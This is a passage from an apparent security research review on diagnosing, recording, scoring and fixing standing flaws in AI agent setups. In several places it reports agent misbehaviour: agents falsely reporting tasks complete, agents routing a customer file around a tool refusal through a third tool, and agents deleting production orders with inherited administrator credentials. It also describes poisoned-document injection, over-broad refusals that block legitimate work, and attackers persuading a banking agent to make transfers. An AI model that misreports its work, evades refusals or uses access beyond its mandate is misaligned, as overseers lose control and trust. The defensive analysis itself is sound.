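Chen and colleagues used the recurring repairs to build HarnessFix, a program that diagnoses and changes a harness. In one of its test cases, an agent had to request a payment. The payment tool's documentation said that an email address was required, but the agent left it out and the request failed. The harness hid the error and reported success. Its completion check accepted this report, so the agent declared the task finished although no payment request existed. HarnessFix handles such a case in five stages:

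1. It divides the log into steps and links each one to the information it used, the decision that led to it, and the relevant code or prompt in the harness.
2. It works backward from the failure to the responsible steps and harness layers.
3. It merges diagnoses from different runs that point to the same cause into one flaw record, since a single failure may be an accident.
4. It selects a type of repair and writes a specification of which files may change and what the harness must do afterward. Here, the harness must show errors and require evidence of a real effect before it accepts a task as complete.
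5. It tests the change on separate tasks and accepts it only if the flaw improves without too many new failures elsewhere.

Three people labelled 80 failed runs to check the diagnoses. HarnessFix found the responsible step in 85.0% of them, compared with 55.0% when it had only the raw log. Agents with the repaired harness also completed more tasks on all four benchmarks. The results with GPT-5 mini were:

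| Benchmark | Kind of task | Completed before | Completed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Research questions | 43.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 45.3% | 57.3% |
| AppWorld | Tasks in simulated apps | 36.7% | 43.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified | Command-line work | 17.6% | 26.5% |

The last test used only 34 tasks, so its gain is about three more completed tasks per run. The diagnosis stage seems to matter, since the result on GAIA fell from 61.7% to 51.1% when the researchers removed it.

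The harness repaired for GAIA with GPT-5 mini also raised the scores of four other models by 5.5 to 9.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that at least some of the flaws were in the harness, because a fix specific to one model would be less likely to help the others. But the tests measured completed tasks, not unauthorised actions. A change that helps an agent complete more tasks could also give it too much access, so a security team would need to test for that separately.

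### Where attribution breaks down

**Incomplete logs.** *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) estimates that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers can't reliably find the cause of the failure from logs that contain only the agents' outputs. Even a more detailed log may not show where malicious content entered the system.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes such a case in GPT-Researcher, an agent that writes research reports. One report contained false information, and the log pointed to a poisoned document in the agent's knowledge base but did not record which function call had loaded it. The source code had 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content, and the log ruled out only 377 of them.

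Cai and colleagues' program, Origin, traces how data moves through an application's code and groups the code by the kind of source it deals with, such as web pages or stored files. An analyst can then limit the search to calls that read stored files, for example. In all eight attack incidents the researchers studied, across five applications, Origin correctly identified the call where the attack entered. If the application logged that call's inputs, the analyst can find out which file to remove. If not, the developers know where to add logging. Origin is designed for applications whose code sets the order of operations, so it doesn't cover agents such as OpenClaw, where the model chooses what to do next.

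**Randomness.** The same model can respond differently to the same input, even at settings meant to prevent this, because providers' computers vary slightly in how they do the arithmetic. Shah's program therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions. One rerun without a failure proves little, just as a few tests can miss a path the agent rarely takes.

**Causes that work only together.** Who&When names one step per failure, even where several mistakes contributed. Shah divides the blame between steps but still gives none to standing conditions, such as the password and the approval settings, because they are the same in every rerun. An investigator could apply the same calculation to conditions by rerunning the task with each one switched on and off. If the orders are deleted only when the password is readable and approvals are off, each condition gets half the responsibility,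 and removing either one prevents the deletion.

Most of these methods start from a task that the agent failed to complete. A run in which the agent completes its task but leaks a password would never enter a dataset of failed runs. Some datasets also exclude failures that a security team would want to examine. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. That is reasonable for research on agents' mistakes, but a broken connector could have caused some of those 12 failures.

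Apart from Origin and the graph-based audits described earlier, little work traces security failures in particular. *AttriGuard* (2026) applies causal attribution to tool calls, but as a runtime defence against prompt injection. It looks at what caused a tool call because attackers can easily reword text so that it doesn't look suspicious. The accuracy figures for Who&When and HarnessFix don't show how well those methods would identify the cause of a leak or an unauthorised deletion.

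### When a failure justifies recording a standing flaw

No published test sets out how much evidence an investigator needs before linking a failure to a standing flaw. The definition of an APV and the methods above suggest four things to establish:

| What to establish | Evidence in the deleted orders case |
|---|---|
| The condition existed at the time | Dated copies of the settings show that approvals were off and the password was in the folder |
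| The harmful action depended on it | The database log shows the administrator's account deleting 412 orders at the time of step 5 |
| Changing it would have stopped the effect | The same command fails on a copy of the database when the account is read-only |
| It outlasts the run and affects other expected tasks | The password is still there, and the agent can also use it during debugging |

The test on a copy is the most important because it distinguishes a cause from a coincidence. The investigator should send the recorded command directly instead of asking the agent to repeat the task. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence than either log because it may not reflect why the agent acted.

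A single failure can be enough for a company to find a flaw in an agent's setup, because it can inspect a password file and test an account directly. HarnessFix relies on a pattern of failures because it has to infer the flaw from the runs. Even repeated failures don't prove that the setup is flawed, since a model may make the same mistake in any harness. Trying the task with another model helps to distinguish a flaw in the setup from a flaw in the model. If several models cause the same damage with the same access, fixing the access is more promising than trying to improve any one model's judgement.

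Sometimes only part of the evidence is available. If the database log has expired but the password is still in the folder, the company can record the flaw as confirmed and its link to the deletion as suspected. The flaw needs fixing whether or not it led to the deletion, but knowing whether it did helps the company decide what else to investigate, such as whether the same account made other unnoticed changes.

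Investigators should also be ready to conclude that a dangerous setup did not cause a failure. Suppose the same agent, with the same password and approvals turned off, misreads a table and reports the wrong sales total. It would have made the same mistake with a read-only account and every approval turned on.

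## What a lasting record contains and how it is ranked

Salomon and colleagues propose a separate record for a standing flaw, which has at least eight fields and moves through five stages. They don't give rules for deciding which alerts belong to which record or a score for ranking records, so a company has to work out both for itself.

### The eight fields

The middle column below condenses the record that Salomon and colleagues filled in for the DROP TABLE case. The right column gives the likely result of leaving each field blank.

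| Field | In the DROP TABLE case | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and class | Development agents can alter production tables without a check; unsafe agency configuration and collapsed environment boundaries | Two teams open separate records for the same flaw |
| Exposure window and scope | Three developers' agents, for as long as each had both disabled approvals and production access | The team fixes two machines and misses the third |
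| Mandate basis | Authorised debugging, with a note of whether anyone explicitly asked for changes to production tables | Reviewers can't tell whether the agent exceeded its authority or only skipped a check |
| Effective authority and gap | Inherited credentials reach production tables, and no independent check separates scratch tables from critical ones | The record says only "approvals disabled", and nobody can judge whether that matters |
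| Evidence | Agent settings, session records, database logs, the later review and the two deletions | An owner who disputes the flaw has nothing to examine |
| Owner and disposition | Named owners for the platform, identities and database controls; a decision to fix the flaw or accept it until a review date | Each team assumes that another is dealing with it |
| Remediation | Read-only production access by default, temporary extra rights, and further authorisation before changes to production tables | The team adds an alert for DROP TABLE and considers the work done |
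| Closure evidence | A dated retest of every affected setup | "Closed" may mean only that the alerts stopped |

An ordinary ticket may already have an owner, a fix and some evidence. The mandate and effective authority fields are less familiar and take the most work.

### Measuring the exposure window

The exposure window starts when the dangerous conditions first exist together, which may be long before the first alert. Suppose a developer turns approvals off on 3 March and copies a production password into the project folder on 20 March. An alert fires on 14 May, and the developer removes the password on 2 June. The window is 74 days, from 20 March to 2 June. An investigator who searched only the 19 days after the alert could miss earlier damage.

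Each machine needs its own window, since developers change their settings at different times. The start of a window may be uncertain. If the oldest saved copy of the settings dates from 1 April and already shows both conditions, the record should list 1 April as the first verified date, with a note that the exposure may have begun earlier.

### Five stages and the permitted endings

Salomon and colleagues divide the work into five stages:

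1. Discover and validate: join the evidence and confirm that the agent can reach a consequential effect.
2. Scope and assign: list the affected agents, users, repositories, credentials, connectors and environments, then record the exposure window and name an owner.
3. Decide: fix the flaw, reduce it or accept the risk.
4. Change the posture: for example, narrow an account, add an approval or separate test systems from production.
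5. Verify closure: show that the effect is gone, narrower or reliably gated everywhere it applied.

When someone accepts a risk, the security posture stays the same, and the record must name that person and give a review date. The record also has fields for compensating controls, such as extra monitoring, and for the exception's expiry date. For example, a company might accept the risk of a database account with broad access until a supplier adds read-only access in the spring.

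The proposal doesn't make clear whether accepting a risk closes its record. It lists acceptance among the events that end a record's open status, but the acceptance's expiry date implies that someone must review the record again. A separate "accepted" status would be safer, with the record reverting to "open" if the date passes without a new decision. The acceptance should also lapse if the posture gets worse, because a manager who accepted the risk of an agent reading customer data hasn't accepted the risk of it deleting the data.

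A working system also needs a way to close a record as invalid, when validation shows that an enforced control already blocks the effect, or as a duplicate of another record. At the CVE Program's July forum, Ken Williams of Broadcom said that organisations sometimes find a flaw themselves and then receive an outside report of it months later. A stable identifier and a clear description of the effect make such duplicates easier to match.

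### When alerts share a record

Alerts belong in one record if the same realistic change to the agent's authority or controls would have prevented them all. This test adapts the CVE rule that flaws with independent fixes get separate identifiers. The change has to be realistic because removing every credential would prevent almost any alert, and the company would end up with one enormous record. The six APV patterns are a poor basis for grouping alerts because many unrelated flaws fit the same pattern.

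In this invented example, a retailer has coding agents on its developers' laptops and a support agent that answers customers' emails. Ten alerts arrive in a month:

| Alert | What it reports | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The database log shows 300 deleted orders | A |
| 2 | A laptop monitor reports the command behind alert 1 | A |
| 3 | A scanner finds a production password in a script | A |
| 4 | Someone changed the database's time limit | A |
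| 5 | A new database account has full rights | A |
| 6 | An agent copied the customer table to a shared folder | A |
| 7 | The support agent sent an invoice to an unknown address | B |
| 8 | The support agent sent one customer's order history to another | B |
| 9 | The support agent emailed 40 outside addresses at once | B |
| 10 | The support agent emailed the file from alert 6 to a contractor | A and B |

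Record A covers coding agents that can use a production administrator's password without approval. Removing the password from the laptops would have prevented alerts 1 to 6. Record B covers a support agent that can email anyone without a check. An enforced check on recipients and attachments would have prevented alerts 7 to 9. Either change would have prevented alert 10, so that alert belongs to both records. Alerts 1 and 2 are reports of the same deletion, so they should count as one manifestation.

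Whatever happens to the two records, the company still has to respond to the alerts by replacing the leaked password, removing the new account and asking the contractor to delete the file.

The same test helps when the configuration changes. If another developer copies the password, the company adds that developer's machine to record A. If the company replaces the administrator's account with a read-only one, the agents can no longer delete orders but can still copy the customer table, so record A stays open and its effect is narrowed. If the support agent gains a tool for issuing refunds without approval, the company needs a third record, because the check on emails wouldn't stop a refund. If the password reappears after record A has closed, reopening it preserves the evidence that the flaw came back.

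The kinds of drift that Dutta and Moharir tested for should each prompt a review, but none automatically calls for a new record.

### What a CVSS score says about an agent

Some flaws don't need ranking because they are quick to fix. Deleting a password from a folder, for example, may take minutes. Chris Nims of Capital One told the CVE Program's forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. Ranking matters more when the fix is slow or disruptive, such as separating a test database from production.

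Ranking usually starts with CVSS. In version 4.0, according to *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), the assessor's ratings produce a six-digit code that corresponds to a score in a table of 270 entries. The assessor rates damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems, which suits agents because they can pass harm on through their connectors.

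NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS is not a measure of risk. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from the CVSS SIG, which maintains the system, strongly recommends adding the optional ratings for current threats and for the customer's environment. The complaint that CVSS ignores context therefore applies mainly to teams that use only the base score.

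Even the full CVSS system doesn't rate how easily text can redirect an agent, or how much more dangerous a tool becomes alongside others. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to assess agent skills. Skills in its "data exposure" category averaged only 1.84 on CVSS and those in "supply chain" averaged 2.30, although the model classified both groups as suspicious. The same model produced the CVSS ratings and the verdicts, so the contrast shows what each method emphasises but not which is right.

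CVSS also assumes an attacker, but the DROP TABLE case had none. An assessor would have to imagine one, perhaps someone who plants instructions in a web page, and the score would depend on the attack they imagined.

### One flaw scored with CVSS and AIVSS

OWASP's AI vulnerability scoring system (AIVSS) starts with the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The project released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security company Spektion still listed it as the current version in mid-2026.

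The assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten factors: autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changeable identity, work with other agents, and ability to modify itself. If C is the CVSS base score and F is the total for the ten factors, then:

uplift = (10 − C) × (F/10) × T

AIVSS = (C + uplift) × M

T reflects evidence of exploitation. It is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M reflects existing protections. It is 1 if they are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

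One of OWASP's worked examples resembles the flaws in this field closely. An agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session and uses them for later actions without further scrutiny. An attacker needs only an ordinary account and could take full control of the system, though the harm wouldn't necessarily spread to others. CVSS gives this flaw 8.7, which is high. The agent gets full points for seven factors, half for two and none for self-modification, so F is 8. The calculation is:

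uplift = (10 − 8.7) × 0.8 × 0.97 ≈ 1.01

AIVSS = (8.7 + 1.01) × 1 ≈ 9.7

The flaw moves from high to critical. The change can be much larger for a flaw with a low CVSS score. In another example, the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1 when an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal. OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent after such a large rise, because patching the original flaw won't reduce the risk much. This advice also suits APVs, where there may be nothing to patch.

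The formula makes flaws in powerful agents hard to rank. With F at 8 and a demonstrated attack, any flaw that scores at least 5.4 on CVSS becomes critical unless protections lower the score. CVSS rates three of the ten worked examples critical, while AIVSS rates seven critical and the other three high. OWASP also says to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a company with several critical flaws would need another way to order them.

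The way OWASP's score accounts for protections fits APVs poorly. Strong protections can lower the score by at most a third, so the credentials flaw would still score 6.5 with controls that work reliably. OWASP reasons that no protection can remove all the risk from an unpredictable agent, and it calls the limit provisional. For an APV, however, a control that reliably blocks an effect removes that effect from the agent's effective authority.

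An earlier version of AIVSS, version 0.5, averaged the CVSS score and the factor total. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used it to rate threats to a protocol for payments by agents. One threat, in which an agent reuses a payment authorisation, had a CVSS score of 8.9. Its AIVSS score was 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 where several agents could reuse the authorisation at once. If the factor totals carried over unchanged, version 0.8 would give 9.3 and 9.4, which would move the threat from medium to critical.

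People can apply the method consistently. Eight raters assessed threats from a set of 25 under version 0.5, and pairs of raters arrived at the same severity band 92.3% of the time. They had detailed instructions and practice examples, and the researchers calculated the scores for them. Their agreement does not show that threats with higher scores cause more harm.

### Evidence of exploitation

A company can also prioritize flaws that attackers already exploit. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists CVEs with confirmed attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days.

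The security company Expel tracked more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2%. Expel counts published demonstrations and EPSS scores as evidence, so the share with confirmed attacks may be lower. One flaw in Langflow had an EPSS score of 99.84% and was added to the KEV catalogue on 25 March 2026. An OpenClaw flaw scored only 8.02%, although exploits for it were available.

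A low EPSS score isn't strong evidence that a flaw is safe. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found very little agreement among them. Of the vulnerabilities that later entered the KEV catalogue, fewer than 20% had ever scored above 50% on EPSS before they were listed. EPSS may do better on other products, but confirmed exploitation is a stronger reason to act than a prediction.

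An APV usually has no CVE, so it won't appear in either system. The nearest substitute is the company's own list of manifestations, which can show that agents already cause the effect in practice. An empty list is much weaker evidence that they don't, as the third developer's agent in the DROP TABLE case shows.

The record also needs to keep evidence of malice separate from exposure. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) rated 6,309 published agent skills on both. It found high or critical exposure in 1,306 skills with a benign verdict, compared with 315 that it flagged as threats. A company that ranked skills only by signs of malice would put most of the highly exposed ones at the bottom.

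Decision trees are an alternative to scores. In CISA's version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an analyst considers whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, and how it would affect the organisation's work and public well-being. The answers lead to one of four priorities, from routine tracking to immediate action. OWASP's project is drafting a version for agents. A decision tree could suit APVs better than a score because it produces a decision, but the question about attackers would have to cover accidents too.

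### Does scoring the combination rank risk better?

Salomon and colleagues predict that a model will rank risks more like experts do if it considers a whole posture rather than one setting. They call this hypothesis "compositional severity". To test it, they would count inversions, or pairs of risks that the model and the experts rank in opposite order, but they report no such test.

Suppose agent X has approvals off, no sandbox and several unreviewed skills, but runs on a disposable machine with no useful credentials. Agent Y has approvals off and a production administrator's password, but its other settings are sound. A model based only on approvals ranks them equally. One that counts bad settings gives X three points and Y two, although most experts would surely consider Y more dangerous. A model based on what the settings allow in combination ranks Y first.

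The proposed comparison is too easy because a model given the whole posture has more information than one given a single setting, so it would probably do at least as well. Comparing the whole-posture model with a simple count of bad settings would better test whether combinations of settings matter.

Indirect evidence suggests that they do. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 651 agent skills that had each passed a check for dangerous capabilities, then applied the same rules to all 211,575 possible pairs. For example, one skill might read files and another might send data over the network, which together could allow a leak. The rules flagged 22.25% of the pairs, and a check of single skills would have missed all of them.

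However, the researchers estimated that only 18.2% of all these warnings described a real risk, based on 200 that a person reviewed with help from two language models. A score that treated every flagged combination as dangerous would therefore mostly produce false alarms.

The model also affected whether an agent used its capabilities dangerously. When the researchers directly asked agents to download and run a suspicious program, Claude Haiku 4.5 at least began the download in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after downloading, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison, agents complied most often with no skills installed. The skills determined which capabilities were available but didn't make the model more willing to misuse them. A score based only on tools and permissions would give all these agents the same rating.

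Researchers have suggested ways to calculate a combined score. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) breaks an attack into steps, combines ratings of how easy they are, and adds the damage only at the end so that it isn't counted at every step. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) multiplies the chance that an agent takes a path by the chance that the path leads to harm. Small risks add up over many paths. If each of 100 independent paths carries a 1% risk, the chance of harm is 63%. Real paths often aren't independent because they share a credential or a control, and the paper presents its calculation only as an approximation.

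Dutta and Moharir's score for a whole agent comes closer to rating a posture. It combines the agent's autonomy, the power of its tools, the sensitivity of its data, external exposure, lasting memory and weak governance. Dutta and Moharir compared the score with another scoring method, but not with experts' rankings or later harm. None of this work tests the hypothesis, and no validated score for APVs exists.

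Until one does, Salomon and colleagues suggest weighing impact, reachable systems, autonomy, the number of agents and users affected, observability, persistence, the gap between the agent's expected tasks and the authority it actually has, and past occurrences. In the retailer's case, the vulnerability in record A affects more machines and could destroy the order database, while a stranger could exploit the one in record B just by emailing the support agent. The company might reasonably fix A first if it has no recent backup, or B first if it has one.

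## Fixing a lasting flaw and proving it closed

In the retailer's record A, coding agents that could use a production password without approval deleted orders, put the password in a script, changed a database setting, created an account with full rights and copied the customer table to a shared folder. The company could respond in at least six ways:

| Fix | What it changes | Which of the five actions it stops | Main cost |
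|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against one command | The list of refused commands | The deletion, if the agent words the command as the rule expects | Some harmless commands fail too |
| Instruction in the prompt | What the model reads | None reliably, though all may become rarer | Almost none |
| Approval step | Who decides before a command runs | Any that the person notices and refuses | Interruptions |
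| Narrower credential | What the account can do | With a read-only account, the deletion, the changed setting and the new account | Some legitimate work needs temporary extra rights |
| Enforced check before each call | Which calls go through, judged by their details | Any that breaks a written rule, if the call passes through the check | Writing the rules, and a short delay |
| Separated environments | What the agent's machine can reach | All five, because production and its password are out of reach | A realistic test copy, and another way to do production work |

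### Rules and instructions

Rules against single commands are popular because they are quick to write. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Their program worked out which file operations each list targeted, such as reading or deleting a file, then ran other commands in a sandbox to see whether any had the same effect. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that targeted it missed at least one such command. Fully blocking file reading would require adding 217 commands to a list on average.

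These gaps matter most if an attacker is choosing the commands, as Chen and Lin assume, but an agent can also get around a rule while doing an ordinary task. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) told agents to put a customer file in a folder that an outside vendor collects every night. A rule stopped one tool from moving the file there. In half of the tests, the refusal included a routine troubleshooting hint to use a second tool. With the hint, GPT-4o mini delivered the file in 9 of 10 runs, always through a third tool that appeared in neither the rule nor the hint. Without the hint, it stopped every time. Two other models often used the third tool first, so they got no refusal in those runs. Across the three models, the file reached the vendor's folder in at least 30 of 60 runs.

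Command rules also block legitimate work. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports 64 refusals over seven weeks. In 54 of them, the harness refused the agent's whole chain of commands although only one involved anything protected.

Instructions in the prompt are worth adding because they are easy to add and sometimes help, but the agent can still do everything it could do before. Stating the limits of the task cut the failure rate from 17.1% to zero in one of Qu and colleagues' tests, though it helped much less across their full benchmark. Lian and colleagues found that prompt rules were less effective than the best harness changes at stopping agents from getting around refusals.

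### Approval steps

An approval step could stop all five of the retailer's failures, but only if the person reads and understands the request. Chen and Lin cite data showing that users approve 93% of requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness, but people who almost always say yes can easily miss a harmful one. Salomon and colleagues recommend requiring approval only where an agent's authority becomes consequential.

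Even a careful approval may not apply to what the agent eventually does. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover the action that took place. In the other five, it remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. The paper proposes checking the approval again when the change takes effect. Approvals also need to cover every route to an action. About a third of the malicious skills that Wang and colleagues retested still worked under strict approval settings.

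### Narrower credentials

The protection from a narrower credential doesn't depend on the agent's judgement or a person's attention. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it becomes. The difficulty is deciding what access each task requires.

Models are not yet reliable at deciding what access an agent needs. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 command-line tasks and asked which files the agent should be able to read, change or run. The models often left out access that the task needed and also granted access that was unnecessary or sensitive. With more reasoning time, the models still made mistakes, and each one erred more consistently towards granting either too much access or too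 little.

Splitting the work into two steps raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it made attacks less successful for every model tested. The model first simulated the task to find everything it might need, then reviewed each permission and removed those it couldn't justify.

Sometimes there is no single correct permission to grant. An agent might find a meeting's time by reading either a calendar or a mailbox, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found such ties in 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's services, and in 3.2% of tasks for Google's. Microsoft's scale for rating permissions didn't always help to choose between them, since it gave the same level to one that gave access to 11 operations and one that gave access to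 355. A person has to decide, directly or through a company policy, which kind of access matters more.

An agent may need a file for one step but keep access to it for the rest of the task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) presents a program that grants access when the step begins and withdraws it when the step ends.

Restrictions can make agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents with increasingly strict limits on network access, files and system privileges. Under the strictest limits, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167.3%. The study didn't measure how much harm the limits prevented.

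### Checking each call before it runs

Some decisions depend on the details of a call, such as a refund's amount and recipient. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a program outside the model that checks every tool call against written rules. Each agent has a signed "passport" listing the actions it may take and its limits, such as the largest payment. The program refuses a call if the passport is inactive, the action isn't listed, no rules exist for that action, or the call breaks a rule. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, not counting network delay.

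Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the software, tested this in a public contest where people tried to talk a banking agent into making transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) under permissive rules and in none of 879 under the strictest rules. This shows that the check can hold even when the model has been fooled. However, the strictest rules gave the agent no permitted actions and a spending limit of $0, so they would have blocked legitimate transfers too. The contest is therefore weak evidence of how well such checks separate good payments from bad ones.

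A check like this complements a sandbox. If an agent with a $100 limit tries to pay $500, the check blocks the payment, while a sandbox that allows access to the payment service lets it through. A sandbox can contain damage from an unknown software flaw, which the check can't. Because the check evaluates each call separately, an agent could still exceed the intended total through several small payments.

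Fixed rules can't express everything a user might want. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system called PAuth that derives the permitted calls from the user's request. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance to Citi from a Chase account. PAuth works in three steps:

1. Chase receives the request and uses its own language model to translate it into the exact payment it should expect, which is the Citi balance divided by four.
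2. Citi reports a balance of $400 and signs the figure, so the agent can't alter it.
3. Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. If the agent tries to send $101, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

In tests, PAuth let the agent complete all 100 tasks whose descriptions gave every necessary detail. It let 71 of the 100 original versions, which were often vaguer, run without asking the user. It stopped all 634 calls that departed from the tasks. Translating the request cost each service between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model.

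PAuth "stopped" a call by asking the user for permission, so some of those 634 calls could still go through if users approve nearly everything. The researchers wrote the detailed task descriptions themselves, and real requests may be less clear. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that an attacker who manipulates the request could obtain broader permission than the user intended. It recommends judging such systems by false refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop.

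*SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect the permissions of the people they work with, supports enforcing in code any refusal that a program can decide. The remaining cases depend on the model, which can carry out requests it should refuse or fail at requests the user is entitled to make.

### Does removing authority stop more kinds of harm?

Salomon and colleagues predict that reducing an agent's authority, or adding an independent check, will prevent more kinds of risky action than a rule that matches one observed action. They call this hypothesis "root-control leverage" and haven't tested it.

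The retailer's case fits the prediction. The command rule stops one of the five actions at best, the read-only account stops three, and separating the environments stops all five. But the case is invented, and the comparison is unfair because a rule written for deletions isn't meant to prevent leaks. A control can also do better in such a comparison simply by preventing the agent from doing anything, as Uchibeke's strictest rules did.

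The closest experimental evidence comes from Lian and colleagues, who tried two changes to the harness on four models. Removing troubleshooting hints from refusals reduced the rate at which agents got around high-risk refusals from 63% to 18%. Having the harness also record the refused effect and block any later call that would produce it reduced the rate to zero. Agents still found another way to finish the task after 82% of genuine technical faults, compared with 83% without either change, so the broader control barely reduced useful work. But each scenario involved only one forbidden effect, so the experiment shows that the control blocked more routes to the same harm without showing whether it prevented more kinds of harm.

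The prediction could fail when an agent can cause the harm using only the permissions its task requires. The retailer's support agent has to email customers, so even an account limited to the permissions it needs would let it send one customer's order history to another. A rule that checks the recipient against the name on the order might do more good than narrowing the account's permissions.

A fair test would run the same tasks with no fix, with a rule against one command, with a longer list of rules, and with reduced authority. The longer list and the reduced authority should take about the same effort to set up. Researchers would count the kinds of harm that remained and the legitimate tasks that agents completed.

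### Which flaws are harder for AI agents to repair

When the flaw is in the product's code, a company may ask an AI agent to fix it. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They define an "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerability as one that a language model's action triggers, such as writing a harmful database query that the program then runs, or choosing a dangerous tool. By contrast, a program that runs malicious code while loading a model file has an ordinary flaw, because the model doesn't have to produce anything.

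Researchers reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in AI-related software and found 41 that were triggered by a model's action. They compared these with 75 ordinary flaws in software that uses language models. They tested five repair agents with four models each, for a total of 20 configurations. A repair counted only if it stopped several variants of the attack without breaking the program's normal functions.

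On average, the agents fixed 25.8% of the model-triggered flaws and 36.6% of the ordinary ones. All 20 configurations did worse on the model-triggered flaws. The developers' fixes for these flaws were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the ordinary ones.

Part of the gap may reflect other differences between the two groups. After adjusting for any one factor, such as severity or programming language, the odds of a successful repair were still at least 40% lower for model-triggered flaws. After adjusting for all the factors, the odds were about 22% lower. The best configuration, which used GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 22 of the 41, and newer models may do better.

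The failed repairs often resembled command rules. In one case, a model wrote queries for SQLite, and an attacker could make it write one that created files. The repair agent blocked dangerous words, so the program also refused harmless queries containing "attach". The developers' repair made SQLite itself block the dangerous action, however the model worded the query. A common problem across all the failed repairs was that the patch preserved normal functions but left part of the attack working.

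### How many clean runs are enough

Some fixes only make a failure less likely. After changing a prompt or model, for example, a company can run the agent many times and see whether the failure returns. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n independent runs all miss a failure with rate p, to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, known as the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

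The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be about 3%. The same calculation gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

| True failure rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 17.1% | 16 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Suppose an agent failed in 17.1% of runs before a fix, and then has 16 clean runs. This is good evidence that the fix helped, but it doesn't show that the failure is gone. If the fix had only reduced the rate to 2%, there would still be a 72% chance of 16 clean runs. Even 299 clean runs may not be enough for a busy agent. An agent with a 1% failure rate would have about a 5% chance of that result, and if it did 1,000 such tasks a month, it would fail about ten times a month.

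The calculation applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of cleanup tasks and never during debugging. Sixty debugging runs without a failure would suggest a failure rate below 5% but provide no evidence about cleanup. If the company splits the 60 runs evenly among cleanup, debugging and deployment, it has an 88% chance of seeing a cleanup failure. For a 95% chance, it needs 29 cleanup runs. Real differences between tasks can be large. In Lian and colleagues' study, one model got around refusals that came with a hint in 94% of runs about files, 48% about payments and 33% about code.

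Repeating a task also adds less evidence than the same number of independent runs would, because an agent tends to make the same choices each time. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per task and ρ measures how similar the repeats are, from 0 to 1. With 30 tasks, ten repeats of each and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs give only as much evidence as about 55 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 1% to about 5.5%. New tasks are therefore more useful than extra repeats.

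The formula assumes that future attempts will resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't apply to attackers who adapt. An attacker can learn from each refusal and reuse any message that works, which could raise the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. If the formula applied to Uchibeke's contest, 879 failed attempts would give an upper bound of 0.34% on the success rate. A better reason to expect the contest's strictest setup to keep resisting attacks is that its rules permitted no transfers.

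### Testing a block directly

A block that always gives the same answer to the same call needs a different kind of test. To check that a read-only account can't delete orders, the company should try the deletion itself instead of running the agent 299 times:

1. Send the delete command with the agent's credential and confirm that the database refuses it.
2. Send the same command with the old credential to a copy of the database. It should work, which rules out a typing error or a lost connection as the reason for the refusal.
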